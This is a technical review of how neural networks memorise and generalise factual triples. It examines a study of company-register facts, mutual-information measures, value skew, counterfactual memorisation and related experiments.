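# Memorisation and generalisation of facts in neural networks: the role of structure in the training data

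## What does it mean to memorise a fact, and to generalise to a new one?

A neural network memorises when it reproduces an answer from its training data, and generalises when it correctly answers a question that the data did not contain. Generalising to new facts is difficult because many facts cannot be inferred from others. For example, a network can give a particular company's registration number only if it has stored that number, however much it has learned about companies in general. Other facts can be estimated from related information. A company with "Beijing" in its name very likely has a longitude close to 116 degrees, so a network may give a fair estimate for such a company even if the company was not in its training data.

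Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, found that the kinds of company fact their models memorised best were also the kinds the models most often got right for unfamiliar companies. They attributed both results to correlation between input and output, citing work on shortcuts, which are decision rules that work on familiar data but fail under harder or changed conditions. Judging that explanation requires being clear about "memorise", "generalise" and "easy", which all have more than one meaning in this field.

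### Facts as triples

A fact triple states a fact as a key, an attribute and a value, in that order, as in (SpaceX, CEO, Elon Musk). All the triples that share an attribute form a category of facts, such as the longitudes of all the companies in a register. The format suits experiments because researchers can count triples and mark each one right or wrong, which is very hard to do with facts scattered through ordinary web text.

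Lu and colleagues trained language models, networks that learn to predict how a text continues, to complete each triple with its value. They wrote a sentence template for each attribute and put the company's name into it to make a prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that hold what it has learned) to make the right value more probable. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p(v | k, a), averaged over the training facts, where p(v | k, a) is the probability of the value v after a prompt with the key k and the attribute a. One pass through all the facts is an epoch.

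After training, the researcher gives the model the same prompts and compares its output with the correct values. The memorisation rate of a set D of training facts is

MR(D) = (1/|D|) Σ EM(pᵢ, vᵢ)

where pᵢ is the model's output for fact i, vᵢ is the correct value, and EM, for "exact match", equals 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. Held-out accuracy is the same average over facts whose keys were absent from training. Both measures are strict. A longitude in Lu and colleagues' table runs to about 15 tokens, the fragments into which a model divides text, and one wrong digit makes the answer a miss. The two figures can also lie far apart: a model with half a billion parameters reached a memorisation rate of 100% on 4.3 million facts and a held-out accuracy of about 30%.

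The "memorisation rate" somewhat overstates memorisation, because it includes training facts that the model would have got right without seeing them. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, point out that a correct answer does not show whether the model stored it, inferred it from other facts or simply guessed, as when it derives a nationality from a person's name. Rote storage is narrower and means storing a value for one particular key when nothing else in the data predicts it. To measure how much seeing a fact affects a model's answer, researchers have to compare the model with others that never saw the fact, which is the idea behind counterfactual memorisation.

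### Unseen keys, new wording and derived facts

Held-out accuracy measures one kind of generalisation, the ability to give the value for an unseen key. The literature on facts also uses "generalisation" for two other abilities, and results about those do not apply to this one.

One form of generalisation is answering a question about a known fact when the question is worded in a new way. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When each person had a single biography with its sentences in a fixed order, the models could reproduce the text but not answer plain questions about birthdays or employers. Fine-tuning (further training) on questions and answers about half of the people left accuracy on the other half close to zero. Accuracy on that other half rose sharply when the original training text gave the same facts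 in varied wording and order.

Newer work makes this barrier look lower. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a model memorise 100 invented facts about authors, with a meaningless token in place of the relation, and then fine-tuned it on just one of those facts in ordinary language. Accuracy reached 100% in that wording and 76% in other wordings. Some of the test facts are called "unseen associations", but the model had already memorised all of these facts and only their wording was new.

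The other ability is deriving a new fact from stored ones, for example by reversing one of them. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and then gave them the description and asked for the name. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that the right name was no more probable than a random word. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, still measured accuracy near 0% on reversed facts with standard training. Training methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model fill them in did better, apparently because the model then stores the reversed fact as a separate entry.

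Some facts can't be tested in reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) restricts the reversal curse to relations with a valid inverse. For example, a registration number identifies a single company, but thousands of companies share the status "open".

Combining facts is hard too. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned models on altered facts, such as a new citizenship for some person. The models repeated the new facts correctly 97–100% of the time. On questions that needed one further step, such as who is head of state of that person's new country, they were right only about 30% of the time without writing out intermediate steps. The same models were right 51–55% of the time with facts learned in their original training, and Shi's own training method raised the figure for new facts to 62–71%.

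A model that has stored a company's registration number can in principle give it in answer to any wording of the question, or name the company when given the number. But it has no information from which to work out the number of a company it has never seen. Generalisation to unseen keys, the subject from here on, therefore requires data in which the key contains information about the value. Rewording and derivation do not require this.

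### How much a name gives away

Information theory measures this in bits. The entropy of an attribute,

H(V) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

is the uncertainty about its value before one knows anything about the company, where p(v) is the share of companies with the value v. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(V | F) is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows some feature F of the key. The difference between them is the mutual information,

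I(V; F) = H(V) − H(V | F),

the form in which Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, state it. It is the number of bits by which the feature narrows down the value.

F has to be a feature that several keys share, such as a place name. If F were the whole name, the measure would be useless, because each name occurs only once in a finished register and so trivially determines every value, including registration numbers.

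In an imaginary register, company names follow four patterns, each covering a quarter of the companies. Zhangjiajie is a city in Hunan province.

| Name | Type | Longitude (equally often) | Status | Registration number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangjiajie … Co., Ltd. | limited company | 110.48 or 110.49 | 90% open, 10% closed | four random digits |
| Zhangjiajie … Branch | branch | 110.48 or 110.49 | 90% open, 10% closed | four random digits |
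| Beijing … Co., Ltd. | limited company | 116.40 or 116.50 | 90% open, 10% closed | four random digits |
| Beijing … Branch | branch | 116.40 or 116.50 | 90% open, 10% closed | four random digits |

Take the longitude. Four values are equally common, so the entropy is 4 × 0.25 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The place name leaves two candidates, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the mutual information is therefore 1 bit. The same arithmetic for all four attributes, with the name pattern as F, gives:

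| Attribute | Entropy (bits) | Conditional entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Best guess without the name | Best guess with the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 90% right | 90% right |
| Registration number | 13.29 | 13.29 | 0 | 0.01% right | 0.01% right |
| Longitude | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25% right | 50% right |
| Type | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% right | 100% right |

The status shows value skew, meaning that some values in a category occur more often than others, regardless of the key. A model that always outputs "open" is right for 90% of unseen companies without using their names. The longitude shows input-output correlation, meaning that features of the key narrow down the value. Held-out accuracy does not distinguish between the two, and it would be far higher for the status than for the longitude, even though only the longitude is related to the name.

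This kind of skew occurs in real experiments. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, many of the employers have their headquarters in New York, so always guessing the most common city scored well on the question of where a person works. Hartmann and colleagues describe a measure that corrects for this by comparing the probability of the right value given both key and attribute with its probability given only one of them.

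Conditional entropy is also the part that a network has to store by rote. In the imaginary register, the ending of a company's name determines its type, so a network that has learned the rule needs no further information about each company to give its type. Each registration number takes 13.29 bits to store, whatever rules the network has learned. Morris and colleagues use the same subtraction to define memorisation, counting only the information a model holds about its training data beyond what knowledge of the process behind the data would supply. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to strings from an artificial grammar. Complete knowledge of the grammar gives a compression score of −14.51 bits, so if training strings systematically score lower, the model must have retained which combinations it saw.

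Real categories are less clear-cut, but Lu and colleagues' examples range from arbitrary to almost fully determined. A registration number such as 4310271000119 is close to arbitrary. Its leading digits may encode a district, so a place name may help to predict them, but an exact match also requires the serial digits.

A company's longitude is partly predictable from its name. One of their models had learned the longitude of a Zhangjiajie agricultural company, 110.4939900034971, and gave the same figure for three unseen companies with Zhangjiajie in their names. The figure was correct to the last digit for a construction firm, but off by roughly 300 metres and 1.2 kilometres for the other two, and exact match counts both as wrong. Company type is nearly determined by the name. The model correctly labelled an unseen travel agency's "Lusong Branch" as a branch. It also correctly labelled a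 department store in Changsha as a sole proprietorship, though the only clue was the style of the name.

### What "easy to memorise" can mean

Ease can mean speed, measured by the number of passes over the data, or epochs, that a network needs before it gives the values correctly. Networks memorise facts slowly by this standard. Lu and colleagues' models memorised almost nothing accurately in fewer than 35 epochs, and the number of facts a model could hold levelled off only after about 1,000 epochs. A network may see a well-known fact thousands of times in one epoch if the data is a large collection of web pages.

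It can also mean a high final memorisation rate at a fixed model size. This rate depends heavily on the size. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a network with 1,930 parameters memorised 8.2% of a set of facts about capital cities, and one with 6,220 parameters memorised all of them. Comparing categories by this rate therefore works only if the model is too small to memorise every fact.

The remaining meaning is economy, or how few bits of a network's capacity the category uses. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, note that a passport number holds more bits than a gender. In their invented biographies, a birth date is one of 67,200 equally likely dates and takes about 16 bits to store, while a choice between two pronouns takes 1. They measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. Morris and colleagues, who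 used random strings instead of biographies, found roughly 3.6 bits per parameter.

Speed, final rate and economy can rank the same categories differently. Suppose a network is so small that it can only output the most common value in each category of the imaginary register. It scores 90% on status and 50% on type, so status looks easier. But type takes fewer bits to store. For a million companies, one short rule gives all the types, while an exact record of which companies are open takes about 470,000 bits. Speed and economy can also give different rankings. If the value were the last digit of the sum of the letters' positions in the alphabet, a short rule would determine every value. Yet a network might need very many passes through the data to find that rule, or might never find it and memorise each digit instead.

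Lu and colleagues call a category difficult if its memorisation rate was lower than that of other categories under equal conditions, but this ranking can change with the amount of data. With 100,000 facts per category, their model with 30 million parameters memorised a larger share of longitudes than of social credit numbers (a company identifier) or of the names of legal representatives. With 200,000 facts, a model of the same size memorised 20.9% of the longitudes, 30.7% of the credit numbers and 38.9% of the names. The two experiments may have differed in other respects, such as training time, but how easily a model memorises longitudes clearly depends on more than the longitudes themselves.

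## Do facts that are easier to memorise also generalise better?

Lu and colleagues compared 21 categories of company fact and found that those with a higher memorisation rate also tended to have higher held-out accuracy. They published this comparison, with a repeat on a smaller model, in November 2024 in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

### The company register

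INTSIG, a Chinese data company, supplied the facts as a table with 10 million rows, one per company, and 22 fields. The company's name is the key, and the other 21 fields are attributes. Lu and colleagues used one Chinese template per attribute, such as "In the company information table, the 'Longitude' of the company X is:", in both training and testing, so a test prompt differed from a training prompt only in the company's name. They also tried up to 32 templates on four attributes. The memorisation rate never fell below about 75% of its original level, so they kept to one template per attribute.

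The main model had 44 million parameters and learned 10 million facts, starting from random initial values. Only 5.1 million of these parameters are in the layers that process the prompt. The rest form the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. If each company contributed all 21 of its facts, as in the capacity experiments, the training set covered about 476,000 companies, or 5% of the register. The researchers then tested the model on companies outside the training set. They do not state how many companies they tested or how many epochs the training took.

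Ten million facts were far too many for this model. In a separate experiment, a model of the same size could hold no more than about 800,000 facts at a memorisation rate of 95%, even after 1,000 epochs. This overload made it possible to compare categories by memorisation rate. The half-billion-parameter model memorised all of its training facts, so its rate would have been the same for every category.

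### Results by attribute

For each attribute, Lu and colleagues plotted one bar for the memorisation rate and one for the held-out accuracy. They write that the two are highly correlated, but they give no correlation coefficient and print no values on the bars. The bars for the 44-million-parameter model appear in this order:

| Position | Attributes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | social credit number, organisation number, registration number | 91110105MA…, 707414389, 4310271000119 |
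| 4 | legal representative | Lidong Zhang |
| 5–7 | start of business term, incorporation date, founding date | 2003.11.15, 2006.12.04, 2003.11.2 |
| 8–11 | longitude and latitude on the map service Amap, longitude, latitude | 116.498, 39.928, 116.497976, 39.928384 |
| 12 | registered capital | ¥10⁵ |
| 13–14 | registration authority, district code | Shanghai AIC, 430182 |
| 15–16 | company type, type code | Co., Ltd., 2190 |
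| 17–18 | status, status code | Open, 0003 |
| 19–21 | representative's title, title code, type of representative | Executive Director, 490A-Person in Charge, Individual |

Lu and colleagues do not explain the order, but it looks like a ranking from low scores to high. The chart for the smaller model, with 30 million parameters, has the same order except that the founding date and the incorporation date are swapped, which a fixed layout would not explain. If the order is a ranking, the categories had almost the same order of difficulty for both models, even though the larger one has about four times as many parameters outside its embedding table.

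Their other experiments fit the order in the table and give some idea of how much memorisation differs between categories. A model with 20 million parameters memorised roughly 94–99% of 400,000 representatives' titles and 70–90% of 400,000 company types. By contrast, the model with 30 million parameters that trained on 200,000 facts per category memorised less than 40% of the credit numbers and of the representatives' names.

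Longitude fits this pattern less well. In the same experiment, the model memorised a smaller share of the longitudes than of the credit numbers. Longitude was probably the easier of the two to predict for held-out companies, because a place name in a company's name is a good clue to its longitude but a poor clue to the serial part of its credit number. Lu and colleagues did not measure held-out accuracy in that run.

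Held-out accuracy was above zero for most attributes, which implies that it was zero for some, presumably the identifiers. An overall average does not show how accuracy differs between attributes, so results are needed for each one. For example, if the categories are equally large, the half-billion-parameter model's average of 30% could come from always guessing correctly in six or seven categories and never in the others, or from modest success in all of them.

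The 21 categories also overlap, so they provide fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence. A type code repeats the company type, a status code repeats the status, and all four coordinates describe the same location. The three dates are often close together. Counting each of these groups once leaves 14 distinct kinds of fact. If the correlation coefficient were 0.8, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.56 to 0.92 for 21 independent categories, but from 0.47 to 0.93 for 14. The relation might therefore be much weaker in another set of facts, even if it is very clear in this one.

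### How the models guessed

To explain why the models could guess at all, Lu and colleagues examined individual answers in three categories: longitude, registered capital and company type.

For longitude, the useful cue is a region name, as with the three unseen companies in Zhangjiajie. The one whose longitude the model got exactly right matches the training company to 13 decimal places. The last decimal place corresponds to about ten nanometres on the ground, so the two values cannot be separate measurements of two sites. The register probably took its coordinates from a service that returns one standard point for several addresses. If so, whether the model gets a longitude exactly right depends on how often the register repeats a point, as well as on how well a region name narrows the location.

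Registered capital is the money that a company's owners commit to it, recorded in the register as a power of ten. Here the cue is the kind of business. The training data included a fruit shop in Jishou with a capital of ¥10⁴, and the model gave the same figure for two unseen fruit shops. This was right for the one in Yongzhou, but the one in Yueyang had ¥10⁵. The training data also included an asset management company in Beijing with ¥10⁸, and the model gave that figure for a financing guarantee company in Hunan and an urban investment group in Xiangtan. This was right for the Hunan company, but the Xiangtan group had ¥10⁹. In both errors the model had the rough size of the company right and was off by a factor of ten, but exact-match scoring gives no credit for that.

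Company type was the easiest of the three. The model was right about all seven unseen companies in the published examples. Five of their names contain most of the answer, because they end in "Co., Ltd." or "Branch". The names of the other two, both sole proprietorships, have no such ending.

The mistakes in these examples are more informative than the correct answers, because a model that follows a cue will give similar answers wherever the cue occurs, including where they are wrong. This happened with the fruit shops and the Zhangjiajie companies. But Lu and colleagues selected the examples, so the scores of one out of three, two out of four and seven out of seven are not estimates of accuracy. They also show no examples from the identifiers, where guessing should fail if their explanation is right.

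A more convincing test would be to replace "Zhangjiajie" with "Beijing" in an invented company name, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and see whether the predicted longitude moves by about six degrees. Lu and colleagues report no such test.

### More training facts, better guesses

Guesses about unseen companies also improved as the training set grew. Lu and colleagues trained models with 44 million and 97 million parameters on different numbers of facts, up to about 12 million, and measured the cross-entropy loss on unseen ones. The loss followed a power law,

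L(D) = D_c · D^(α_D)

where D is the number of training facts, and D_c and α_D are constants fitted to the measurements. The loss falls as D grows, so α_D must be negative in this form. Doubling the number of facts multiplies the loss by 2^(α_D), whatever the starting point. The paper does not give the fitted constants, but with an exponent of −0.1, for example, each doubling would reduce the loss by about 7%.

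Loss can fall without any gain in held-out accuracy, because it falls whenever the model gives the right value a higher probability, even if another value remains more likely. A model that learns to associate fruit shops with small sums has a lower loss on the shop in Yueyang, although its answer is still wrong under exact match. The power law therefore describes how quickly the model narrows down the possible values, not how many answers it gets exactly right.

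Nor can the loss follow this formula indefinitely. The average loss on new companies splits into two parts,

L = H(V | F) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

where F is here everything that a company's name reveals about the value, p is the true distribution of values given F, and q is the distribution that the model predicts. The second term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and better training can reduce it towards zero. The first term is the uncertainty that remains for anyone who knows only the name, and no amount of training data removes it.

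In the imaginary register of the previous section, the average loss per fact for a new company cannot fall below 3.69 bits, the average conditional entropy of the four attributes. Nearly all of that loss comes from the registration number. Under the formula, however, the loss approaches zero as D grows. A curve for real companies must flatten at some point, even if it follows a power law over the range that Lu and colleagues tested.

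They note that the loss of language models on ordinary text follows a similar law, and infer that models learn facts and general knowledge by similar mechanisms. This argument is weak because very different learning processes can produce curves of the same shape. A simpler explanation is that a larger training set contains more of the place names, trades and name endings that occur in unseen companies. For example, the model can't place a company in Zhangjiajie if it was never trained on the longitude of another company there.

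### Is correlation the common cause?

Lu and colleagues conclude from the results by attribute and the three case studies that memorisation and generalisation both depend on the correlation between input and output. They argue that when the correlation is strong, the model can learn many facts together through one pattern, which also works for unseen companies. When it is weak, the model has to store each fact separately and learns nothing it can apply to a new one.

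The argument is plausible, and the case studies make it quite likely that correlation explains much of the generalisation. The evidence for its role in memorisation is less direct, because all the examples are the model's predictions for unseen companies. The only support for that role is that the two sets of bars rise together, which other properties of a category could also cause.

To test the claim directly, researchers would need to measure the correlation for each attribute. They could estimate the mutual information I(V; F) between the value and features such as the place name, the trade and the ending of the company's name, then check whether attributes with more mutual information score higher on both measures, after allowing for differences in entropy. Lu and colleagues did not measure the correlations, so they based the term "strong correlation" largely on how well a name seems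 to predict the value.

Status, for example, is near the high end of the chart, but it seems hard to tell from a company's name whether the company is still open. The high scores for status may come from value skew instead. If so, they would strengthen the apparent relation between memorisation and generalisation without supporting the explanation.

The setting was also narrow, with all the categories coming from one register in one country. Lu and colleagues also measured capacity on Wikidata, a general database of facts, but did not compare memorisation and generalisation by category there. Their largest model had half a billion parameters, and they ran the comparison by attribute only on models less than a tenth of that size. Each training example was a single isolated fact, whereas facts in running text appear in varied wording and at very different frequencies. They also found that frequency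 and order of presentation affect what a model retains.

### Later evidence

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the comparison on larger models or a different register. The closest study is *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026), which used 70 relations and eleven language models to examine whether facts a model already knows help it learn new ones.

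They took a relation that the model had already learned and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label. If the relation were the country of a city, for instance, "crab" might replace "France" as the answer for Paris. They fine-tuned the model on the new labels for some of the subjects, without giving it the original relation or the relabelling rule, and then tested it on the remaining subjects. A model that had learned the pattern should also label Lyon "crab", because Lyon is in France too.

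The best predictor of success was how easily a linear method, which uses only weighted sums of the model's internal activity values, could read the original answers from that activity. Within each model, the correlation between this readability and generalisation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92, or about 76–85% of the variation. The correlation persisted when Mehri and Schütze controlled for how accurately the model recalled the original facts, how often the subjects occurred in its pretraining text, and how many subjects and answers were used in fine-tuning.

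This agrees with Lu and colleagues in one respect, since generalisation depended on structure that several facts shared. But accurate recall was not enough. Mehri and Schütze call facts "inert" if a model can recall them but cannot use them to generalise in a given task. A model would memorise a relation made up of such facts well but generalise poorly from it. The result also adds another kind of cue. The useful feature was something the model had already learned about Lyon, since nothing in the spelling of the city's name connects it to Paris. Lu and colleagues' main models started from random values and could use only the company's name and the training facts.

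Other studies compare model sizes or stages of training, and they often find that one ability improves as the other declines. *Too Big to Think* reports that as capacity increased, networks shifted from generalising by rules to memorising patterns. Networks of every size generalised worse when they were trained on memorisation and generalisation tasks together.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* tracked memorisation and generalisation during training on an artificial language. Each string had six tokens, and a grammar determined which category of token could come next. The researchers withheld many of the valid combinations from training and measured the probability that three small networks gave to trained and withheld strings over a million training steps.

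At first, the networks gave both training strings and withheld strings higher probabilities as they learned the grammar. In the smallest network, both probabilities stayed close to the level that knowledge of the grammar alone would give. In the two larger networks, the probability of training strings rose above that level, while the probability of withheld strings fell. The gap was widest in the largest network.

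These results are compatible with the finding about company facts. Lu and colleagues compared categories using the same model and amount of training, whereas the grammar study compared different networks and lengths of training on one kind of data. A category with a strong pattern can be both memorised and generalised better than other categories, even though further training on it improves memorisation and damages generalisation.

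The smallest grammar network may be the best parallel to the overloaded model with 44 million parameters, since neither could store everything and a shared pattern saves space. For a model that can store almost every company fact, researchers would have to compare categories by how many epochs or how much capacity each one required.

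## How much of the relation comes from the way it is measured?

Most of the relation may come from the way it is measured. The memorisation rate counts correct guesses, so a category that is easy to guess has a high rate even before the model stores any of its facts by rote. This alone could produce much of the pattern that Lu and colleagues found across their 21 company attributes.

### Guesses inside the memorisation rate

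Suppose a model would get a share g of a category's training facts right even if it had never seen them. If researchers choose the training companies at random, held-out accuracy is a good estimate of g. Of the remaining facts, the model stores a share r by rote. Its memorisation rate is then

MR = g + (1 − g)r

This formula is idealised because it assumes that training on a fact never makes a correct guess wrong. The table applies it to three categories with the same r.

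| Held-out accuracy (g) | Share of the rest stored by rote (r) | Memorisation rate | Memorisation rate minus g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The memorisation rate puts the categories in the same order as held-out accuracy, although rote storage is equally good in all three.

The effect persists even when r varies considerably, as it will in real categories. If g and r vary independently, with g spread evenly from 0 to 0.9 and r from 0 to 0.4, the correlation between memorisation rate and held-out accuracy is still about 0.95. If r is spread evenly from 0 to 1 instead, the correlation is about 0.6.

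Lu and colleagues' main model probably had a low r. It trained on 10 million facts, and a model of its size could hold only about 800,000. If it could guess 30% of its training facts, which was the held-out accuracy of the much larger model, there were 7 million it could not guess. Storing 800,000 of those would make r about 0.11, and the memorisation rate would exceed held-out accuracy by only eight percentage points on average. The estimate is rough because an overloaded model may store more or fewer facts than one filled exactly to capacity, but it suggests that the two sets of bars would have risen together whether or not correlation helps with rote storage.

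Morris and colleagues observed the extreme case in ordinary web text. They gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the models continued it exactly. With very small training sets, the models reproduced every training passage. As the training set grew, their success rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for unseen passages. At that point r is close to zero and the memorisation rate equals g, so the two measures correlate perfectly across any set of categories.

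Both measures also score answers by exact match, which puts long values at a disadvantage. Rounding all longitudes to one decimal place would probably raise both scores for that category without any change in the model.

### Subtracting the guesses

Counterfactual memorisation removes the guesses by comparing models that trained on a fact with models that did not. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) introduced the measure for classifiers, networks that assign labels to inputs. For example i in a training set S, it is

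mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ], with h trained on S, − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ], with h trained on S without i

where xᵢ is the input, yᵢ is the correct answer and h is the trained model. The probabilities reflect the randomness of training, such as the initial parameter values.

Retraining for every example would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training each model on a random 70% of the data, so that for every example, some models were trained on it and others were not. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About 32% of the images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more, and the high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled pictures.

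For a whole category of facts, the average score is the memorisation rate minus g, or (1 − g)r. In the three categories above, this score is 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. The relation has changed sign, and the category that generalises best now appears to be the one the model memorises least.

This reversal is also an effect of measurement. When a model can guess 90% of a category, storage can add at most ten percentage points. If the model gets every training fact right, counterfactual memorisation is exactly 1 − g, and its correlation with held-out accuracy is −1. Feldman and Zhang point out that their image networks were close to this, because they fitted even the hardest training examples. A fairer measure of rote storage is the share of the available room that the model used,

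r = (MR − g) / (1 − g)

which returns 0.2 for all three categories.

For company facts, the result also depends on what the researcher leaves out of training. If a company's type is left out but its type code is included, the model may work out the type from the code. Lu and colleagues left out whole companies, so their models could guess only from the name. Leaving out single facts instead would give higher guessing scores, and therefore lower counterfactual memorisation, for attributes that overlap, such as type and type code.

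### Maps of individual examples

Counterfactual memorisation is how much more accurately models predict a document's tokens if they trained on that document than if they did not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured it for individual documents in three text collections. For each collection they trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65, while a notice about stock options that followed a common template scored 0.04.

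Documents of intermediate difficulty had the highest scores. Models predicted the easiest documents well without having seen them, and predicted the hardest ones badly even after training on them. Part of this peak follows from the definitions. The score is the difference between accuracy on a document with and without training on it, and Zhang and colleagues defined ease as the sum of the same two accuracies. The difference can be large only if one accuracy is near 1 and the other near 0, which puts the sum near the middle of its range.

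Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, made a similar map of 5 million sentence pairs, each an English sentence and its translation into one of five languages. They trained 40 models, each on a random half of the data, and measured the average probability per token that the models gave to the listed translation. Three of their English–Dutch pairs show how the measures can disagree. The last column applies the formula for r, which fits only loosely here because the scores are probabilities, not shares of correct answers.

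| Dutch translation | Score if in training | Score if left out | Difference | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Omits part of the English | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Inaccurate ("lie" becomes "life") | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The closest thing to input-output correlation in this study is the overlap between a sentence and its translation. Dankers and colleagues estimated it by translating the target back into English and counting the edits needed to recover the original. The number of edits had a correlation of −0.49 with the training score and −0.56 with the score for unseen pairs, but little relation to the difference between the two scores. The change of sign did appear for repeated translations, where repetition had a correlation of 0.15 with the training score and 0.22 with the unseen score, but −0.15 with the difference.

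Overlap helped the models to guess translations, and it may also have helped with storage, which is easy to miss. Better guesses leave less to store, so if the difference stays about the same while g rises, the model must be storing a larger share of what it cannot guess. Dankers and colleagues also found that pairs with little overlap still had low training scores after 100 epochs, so the models were not making up for poor guesses by rote. This suggests that the relation does not come only from the arithmetic, at least in translation. The result may not carry over to short facts, such as a company's status or type, because a whole sentence contains far more information.

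### Separating storage from generalisation in bits

Morris and colleagues make the same separation using information instead of correct answers. If X is the data, Θ the process that generates it and Θ̂ the trained model, they define unintended memorisation as

H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

This is the model's information beyond knowledge of the general process, and they count the rest of its information about the data as generalisation.

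In practice, a reference model stands in for knowledge of the process. For a single fact, the estimate is

log₂ max(p_model, p_ref) − log₂ p_ref

where p_model and p_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the correct value. With a perfect reference, a model that has stored every fact in the imaginary register scores the conditional entropy of each attribute: 13.29 bits for a registration number, 1 bit for a longitude and none for a company type.

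The estimate of memorisation depends on the reference model. In their experiments on text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model whose training data included all the data of the model under study. If this larger model had itself memorised some passages, the estimate would be too low.

Their capacity estimate of roughly 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models trained on random sequences, which contain no patterns that a model could generalise from or use to compress the data. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits. They enlarged the dataset until the total amount of information the models stored stopped rising. Small transformers, the standard architecture for language models, stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. These are lower bounds, since training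 may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

At 3.5 bits per parameter, a network with a million parameters could hold at most about 260,000 of the imaginary registration numbers. The same network could hold 3.5 million longitudes at 1 bit each, ignoring the space needed to store the rules and recognise the names. Counting bits therefore still distinguishes the two categories when a model has memorised both completely.

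### When the model memorises everything

Lu and colleagues' largest model shows why such a measure is needed. They trained it on 4.3 million facts twice, once from random parameters and once from the parameters of Qwen-1.5, a language model already trained on general text.

| Starting parameters | Memorisation rate | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 30.43% |
| Pretrained | 100% | 32.64% |

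Pretraining improved the guesses slightly, perhaps because the model already associated some place names with coordinates. Some of the held-out companies may also have appeared in Qwen's original training text. Neither possibility affected the memorisation rate (MR), because MR equals 1 when r = 1, whatever the value of g.

Lu and colleagues avoided this ceiling in one of their smaller experiments. They gave a model 400,000 facts for each easy attribute, such as company type, but only 100,000 for each harder one, such as longitude, so that the easy attributes would not all reach 100%. This kept differences visible within each attribute, but the rates are not directly comparable between attributes with different numbers of facts.

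Guesses also distort measurements of how long a model takes to memorise each category. To reach a memorisation rate of 95%, a model has to store 95% of a category by rote if g is 0, but only half of the facts it doesn't guess correctly if g is 0.9. It will probably reach 95% sooner in the second category, even if the individual facts there are no easier to store. A fairer comparison would count the epochs until r reaches the same level in each category.

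Even then, the answer depends on the definition of memorisation. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) applied three definitions to the same training runs and obtained contradictory results about when, and in what order, models memorised strings. The definitions were recall above a fixed threshold, counterfactual memorisation and contextual memorisation. Contextual memorisation begins only when a model's loss on a string falls below the lowest loss that models ever reach on it without training on it. It never begins earlier than counterfactual memorisation, because it allows for everything a model could still learn about the string from other data.

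### Common values

Value skew can also create the relation without cues. Besides status, it may affect other attributes near the high end of Lu and colleagues' chart, such as the type of representative, because they also have few possible values.

In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) measured how often guessing alone gives the right answer. They studied LAMA, a set of facts used to test what language models had learned from text. Some researchers had tuned their prompts on other facts of the same kind, assuming that these could not reveal the answers. Zhong and colleagues fitted two simple predictors to the tuning facts and tested them on LAMA.

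| Facts | Most common value | Predictor using words in the name |
|---|---|---|
| All relations | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| "Member of" | 2.2% | 59.6% |
| "Manufacturer" | 8.9% | 62.0% |

The most-common-value baseline measures how skewed the values are. The second predictor, a Naive Bayes classifier, also uses cues, such as the word "football" in the name of an organisation that belongs to FIFA. Its score is a minimum estimate of how predictable the values are, since a neural network may use cues that a simple word count misses.

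A more general control is to shuffle the keys. The researcher randomly reassigns the values in a category to different companies and trains a new model. Every value remains as common as before, but the names no longer predict it, so the fall in held-out accuracy measures how much the cues contributed. In the imaginary register, the best possible held-out accuracy would fall from 50% to 25% for longitude but stay at 90% for status.

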